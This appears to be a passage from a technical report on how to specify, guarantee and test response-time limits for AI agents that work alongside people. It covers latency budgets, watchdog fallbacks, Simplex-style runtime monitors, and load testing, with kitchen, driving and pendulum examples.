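Most of these tests measure whether a model makes the right sound at the right time. FD-bench uses recorded speech, which doesn't change in response to the model. OpenAI had people hold 5-to-10-minute conversations with GPT-Live and reports that they strongly preferred it to Advanced Voice Mode, but they were only talking. None of the tests had a person and a model work at the same time on the same document, in the same kitchen or at the same workbench.

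In shared work, an agent can reply quickly but act slowly. Suppose a person says "get the soup off the heat" to an agent with a full-duplex voice. The agent might say "On it" after 0.4 seconds, while a background model takes another four seconds to choose the agent's next move. The quick reply is useful because the person knows they were heard and can go back to chopping. But a person who relies on it will stop watching the pot, and the agent may not act in time.

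The interaction model keeps watching while the background model works, so it could notice that the soup is already gone and drop the plan. That would remove one of the main causes of outdated actions in the cooking games. The *DUPLEXACT* results give some reason to doubt that it would drop the plan, since the models there often took in a remark without changing what they were doing.

A 200-millisecond slice would also fit within the 0.25 seconds between updates in Zhang and colleagues' burger kitchen. An interaction model could in principle choose moves directly instead of only talking about them, but its developers have reported tests only of speech, text and tool use. OpenAI has moved some way towards shared work by letting people use their voice to control a computer and coordinate agents in ChatGPT's desktop app, but its engineering report gives no figures on how well people and agents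 work together.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered grants of $100,000 each for research on topics including independent tests of real-time interaction in real use and ways for people to steer agents during long tasks. A useful experiment would have people do the same job with two versions of one model, only one of which keeps receiving input while it responds. Researchers could then count duplicated jobs, collisions and abandoned plans to see whether continuous perception helps the work as well as the conversation.

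## How can a response-time limit be guaranteed and tested?

A voice model that usually replies in 0.4 seconds can still occasionally be several seconds late, and so can any agent that depends on a large model. Although developers can rarely guarantee that the model will finish in time, they can often guarantee that the system will do something acceptable by the deadline.

### What a requirement has to include

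Nobody can test the statement "the agent responds in real time". A usable requirement has at least five parts. This one, with invented numbers, is for a kitchen where both cooks sometimes go for a plate for the same soup:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event that starts the clock | The person's cook picks up a plate |
| Response that stops it | The agent's cook turns away from the plates |
| Limit | 500 ms |
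| Share of cases that must meet it | 99% |
| What happens otherwise | The agent's cook steps clear of the pot, and a marker shows that the agent is late |

The second part is the easiest to get wrong. If the clock stops when the agent says "On it", a slow agent can pass the test before its cook has moved.

California's rules for driverless vehicles have a similar ambiguity. The state updated them on April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, companies need a communication link for first responders with a 30-second response time, and in an emergency officials can require a company to direct its cars to leave an area within two minutes. The two-minute limit could apply to sending the instruction or to clearing the area,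 and the difference would matter greatly to an ambulance crew.

How often a system must meet its time limit depends on how much harm a late response could do. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, present a public speed test for computers that run a car's perception models. It reports the 99.9th percentile, the time that no more than one input in 1,000 exceeds. They chose that level partly because a stricter one needs more samples, and they wanted companies to be able to finish the tests in about a day rather than weeks. The test covers tasks such as detecting objects in camera images and does not cover language models.

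### Dividing 500 milliseconds

A latency budget divides the limit among the stages between the event and the response. For the plate example, it might look like this:

| Stage | Allowance | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 100 ms | The agent observes the kitchen ten times a second |
| Network, both ways | 80 ms | A reasonably good connection |
| Model | 220 ms | 70 ms to read the input, then 10 tokens at 15 ms each |
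| Action | 50 ms | The cook starts to turn |
| Reserve | 50 ms | – |

Ten tokens are enough to name a macro action but not to include any reasoning. If the game accepted moves only every 250 milliseconds, as in Zhang and colleagues' burger kitchen, the action stage could take that long. The model would then have 20 milliseconds, which is too short even to process the input.

Each stage also has to be more reliable than the whole. If each of the four stages finishes within its allowance in 99% of cases, independently of the others, all four do so in only 96%. To reach 99% overall, the designer can let each stage overrun in at most 0.25% of cases. The chance that any stage overruns is then at most 1%, even if the delays are related.

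Liu and colleagues, who are building the CONFLUX system for calls with a model, propose sending each piece of input with a record of how much of the response-time limit remains. Under a 500-millisecond limit, a picture that is 100 milliseconds old and takes another 150 to upload reaches the server with 250 milliseconds left. The server can then process it before less urgent work, or skip it if the answer would come too late to be useful.

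### What an average hides

If 1% of decisions are late, a job of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of including at least one late decision, even if the average response time is well within the limit. To bring that chance below 1%, the designer would have to cut the share of late decisions to about one in 10,000.

To bring that chance below 1%, the designer would have to cut the share of late decisions to about one in 10,000.

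Real delays are rarely independent, because a busy server tends to stay busy. Suppose that decisions come in blocks of ten and that in 1% of blocks every decision is late. A job of 100 decisions then has only about a 10% chance of including a late one, but when it does, at least ten in a row are late. A person can probably work around one missed decision more easily than ten in a row, so a requirement should limit the number of consecutive late decisions as well as their overall share.

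### Worst-case execution time

Engineers who need a firm limit start from the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on given hardware with any input it may receive. For a short control program, they can often find an upper bound by analyzing every path through the code. A language model's execution time is harder to bound because it depends on the length of the answer, which is not known in advance.

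Fan, Zou and Ma (2025), in *TimeBill*, estimated speed and length separately for a model with 7 billion parameters. They predicted the time to read a prompt and the time per token with average errors of 1.2% and 1.7%. Length was much harder to predict, with an average error of about 43 tokens. They therefore multiply the predicted length by a safety factor k, up to a fixed cap:

planned length = min(k × predicted length, cap)

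TimeBill multiplies the predicted answer length by k, up to a cap. With k = 5, a predicted length of 40 tokens and a cap of 150, it plans for 150 tokens, which take 2.25 seconds at 15 milliseconds each. If that exceeds the time budget, TimeBill discards part of the model's stored input, which speeds up each token but can make the answer worse. With a budget of 5 seconds, raising k to 5 improved the answers and let more of them finish in time. Raising k above 5 made the answers worse because TimeBill discarded too much of the stored input.

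This estimate can still fail if an answer runs to more than five times its predicted length without reaching the cap. Fan and colleagues tested two rules for answers that are about to overrun. One ends the answer and counts it as empty, while the other lets it finish and skips the next few requests. In a shared kitchen, the second rule would deliver an old plan and delay the newer ones.

Even when the amount of computation is fixed, its running time varies. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a neural network with only 769 parameters to balance a pendulum. Across 10,000 samples, one cycle, including communication between two parts of the computer, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest cycle was just within the 4-millisecond limit, but measurement can't rule out a slower one.

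A shared remote server adds queues and network delays that the agent's developer doesn't control. The developer can send a copy of the request to a second server if the first takes unusually long, then use whichever answer arrives first. This helps when one server is busy, but not when the user's connection is slow or the answer would be long on any server.

### Keeping the model within its limit

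The simplest way to limit response time is to cap the length of the output. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) limited a language model to 30 tokens per answer. The model monitored a simulated car and gave the driver instructions, such as to slow down for a stop sign. Each answer had to start with NONE, WARNING or ACTUATE, followed by one sentence. Because that word came first, the program could still use an answer that the cap cut short. A cap would help much less with a reasoning model that reaches its decision only at the end.

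Prahlad and colleagues also ran the model locally, which removes the internet connection and other customers' requests. They timed three sizes of Llama 3 on one workstation and used the slowest of 300 runs as each model's deadline:

| Model size | Deadline | Result at the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 186 ms | The car failed to stop |
| 8 billion | 250 ms | It stopped, with more interventions than the largest model |
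| 70 billion | 613 ms | It stopped nearest the sign, with fewer interventions |

If none of 300 independent runs exceeds a limit, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar runs would exceed it. But the driving software called the model ten times a second, so a 1% rate would mean one late answer every ten seconds on average. The system was also busier in use than during the timing test. Some answers missed the deadline because other parts of the program competed for the computer, requests came in quick succession, and answers took longer when the driving situation changed.

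The slowest model gave the safest result. It took 613 milliseconds to answer, and at 10 meters per second the car travels about 6 meters in that time. The driver, a program with fixed behavior, needed another half second to react, which adds 5 meters. If the requirement is that the car slows down, the time limit has to cover the driver's reaction as well as the model's answer.

When a model is too large to run locally, the developer can reserve capacity on a server. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) associates hard deadlines with dedicated hardware. In *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, Tsai (2026) tested a cheaper arrangement in which urgent and ordinary requests share a server. A learned program decided which requests to accept, using predictions of response time that were sometimes badly wrong. Tsai added a small guard program that reserved a fixed number of places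 for urgent requests in each time window and processed those requests first.

Without the guard, 86–94% of urgent requests missed a deadline of 1.82 seconds; with it, none of 2,880 did. In a related test where the server processed accepted requests in order of arrival, 71% were late, so accepting the right requests was not enough to meet the deadline. The guard also failed when reserved requests came to 119% of the server's capacity, and 69% of them missed their deadline. In a test with bursts copied from real traffic, about a third of urgent requests exceeded the reservation or otherwise went unmet.

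Tsai distinguishes deadlines for single requests from percentiles. A program can enforce a deadline on each request if there is enough capacity and a known limit on processing time. A 95th percentile describes many requests together, so a program can't enforce it request by request, and operators have to measure it continually.

### Acting when the answer doesn't arrive

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, finds that designs increasingly combine heavy reasoning in the cloud with time-critical action on the device. The device then needs a way to detect when an answer from the cloud is late.

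A watchdog timer does this. In its usual form, it triggers a fallback unless another program resets it regularly. For a slow agent, it should also check how old the information behind the newest answer is, since a program that keeps repeating an outdated command would otherwise pass:

```
repeat every 10 ms:
    age = now - newest_answer.observed_at
    if age < 440 ms:
        carry_out(newest_answer)
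    else:
        carry_out(FALLBACK)
```

The 440 milliseconds, the 10 between checks and the 50 for the action make up the 500-millisecond budget. The agent also has to send a new request every 100 milliseconds without waiting for the previous answer. If it waited, each answer would expire before the next one arrived, and the fallback would keep interrupting.

The watchdog is useless if it freezes along with the model, so Nesti and colleagues divided one chip into two isolated parts. The neural network ran under Linux in one part, and a safety monitor ran under a real-time operating system in the other. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether a new command had arrived and whether the pendulum was close to falling.

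This design is an example of the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. It has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculated an instability index:

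index = xᵀPx

Here x contains the angles and speeds of the pendulum and its arm, and P is a matrix that weights them. When the index is below 1, the simple controller should be able to bring the pendulum back upright. The monitor switches to that controller when the index reaches 1, and returns to the neural network only when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. For example, if a push raises the index from 0.3 to 1.05, the simple controller takes over, stays in control when the index has fallen to 0.6, and hands control back to the neural network at 0.09.

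In principle, one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues note that the monitor should therefore test the predicted next state. They left this test out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

A cautious estimate makes the simple controller take over more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce these unnecessary takeovers for mobile robots by switching among several verified controllers according to the situation. When a person is nearby, the safe region must also allow for anything the person might plausibly do before the fallback finishes, which is much harder to calculate than the motion of a pendulum.

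Runtime assurance is the broader name for such methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what the learned part may do, without trying to verify all of it. *GURU* reviews the field, including uses in flight control and spacecraft, and mentions a standard for learned components in aviation that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing.

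### When stopping is dangerous

Many systems stop when they lose their instructions, and during the San Francisco blackout hundreds of cars did so in traffic. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, which is a much safer way to wait for help than stopping in an intersection. It returned the cars to depots in waves.

A designer can look for such problems by asking, for each stage of a task, what would happen if the agent froze there for a minute:

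| Situation | If the agent freezes | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Its cook is in a narrow passage | It blocks the other cook | Step back to the last open space |
| Soup is on the heat | The soup burns | Turn off the heat |
| A robot is holding a hot pot | The person may walk into it | Keep hold and lower the pot onto a clear surface |
| A car is at a dark traffic light | It blocks the intersection | Cross as at a four-way stop, then park |

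Some fallbacks work only if the agent prepares for them. A robot can put down a hot pot only if there is a clear surface within reach, so it should check for one before lifting the pot. If no fallback would be safe during an action, the agent shouldn't start that action while it depends on a slow answer.

The fallback also must not depend on whatever has failed. A second copy of the same model on the same server will probably be late too. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault that affects every identical copy at once. The usual defense there is to use different designs.

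A human helper who serves as a fallback also takes time to respond. At the hearing on the blackout, Waymo told San Francisco officials that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first. A test of remote help should therefore include the case where every vehicle requests help at once.

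### What the person needs to know

The person working with the agent needs to know that it is late, what it last observed and who is in control. A label showing the age of the agent's last observation, like Gutwin and colleagues' delay markers, would cover the first two.

The label should be short and close to the action, since players in Zhang and colleagues' burger game found messages hard to follow while cooking. It should appear only when the delay is long enough to matter, or it will flicker constantly. Prahlad and colleagues limited their driving coach to one corrective instruction per second for a similar reason.

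When the fallback returns control to the model, the agent's cook may suddenly change direction. To prevent this, the program could discard any plan made before the interruption, wait until the model has answered on time several times in a row, and show the cook's next job before it moves. When the agent hands control to the person, the time budget must include the time the person needs to look up, understand the situation and act. The alert in the Tempe crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the handover to work even with a faster alert sound or a clearer message.

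### Testing with the clock running

A speed test can undercount long delays if it waits for each answer before sending the next request. Suppose a server normally answers in 50 milliseconds but freezes for 10 seconds out of every 100 seconds. In that time, a test that waits records about 1,800 fast answers and one slow one, so fewer than 0.1% of its requests take longer than half a second. If requests arrive ten times a second whether or not earlier ones have been answered, at least 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) take that long.

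The benchmark by Shojaei and colleagues includes both kinds of test. In one, each input arrives as soon as the computer has processed the previous one. In the other, inputs arrive at a fixed rate of 12 or 15 per second. Tsai sent requests at the times recorded in real traffic, including bursts, whether or not the server was free. A shared task is more like the fixed-rate and recorded-traffic tests, because the person doesn't stop working when the agent is slow.

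To measure how delay affects people, researchers should vary the delay while keeping the model fixed, as ROAR did with a team of AI players. If the model always answers within 0.5 seconds, the software could hold each answer until 0.5, 1 or 4 seconds after the observation. Each participant would play with every delay, in random order, without being told which delay was in use.

One more condition would separate the effect of the average response time from the effect of occasional long delays. The agent could respond in 0.5 seconds 95% of the time and in 10.5 seconds otherwise, which also averages 1 second. If people did worse with this agent than with one that always took 1 second, the cause would be the slow responses or the unpredictability.

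The results should include the median, 95th and 99th percentile response times, the slowest response and the longest run of late responses. Scores alone can hide the harm from delays, because a person may keep the score up by doing the agent's work. Researchers should also count duplicated jobs, collisions, outdated actions, repeated requests and takeovers, and record how often the fallback ran and whether it helped.

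The fallback needs its own tests because it may rarely run in ordinary use. Testers can cut the network connection, freeze the model or substitute an old answer at each stage of the task. Nesti and colleagues tested their fallback by pushing the pendulum until the neural network lost control, and the simple controller brought it back under control.

Rare failures also require long tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is late, a tester needs about 3,000 independent decisions without a late one. At one decision per second, that is 30 games of 100 seconds. But decisions within a game are not independent. In Tsai's results, the guard had no misses in 720 requests over ten runs for each setting of the learned program. If the requests were independent, the true miss rate would probably be below about 0.5%. But if we count each run as a single trial, the data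 can't rule out a miss in as many as 31% of runs.
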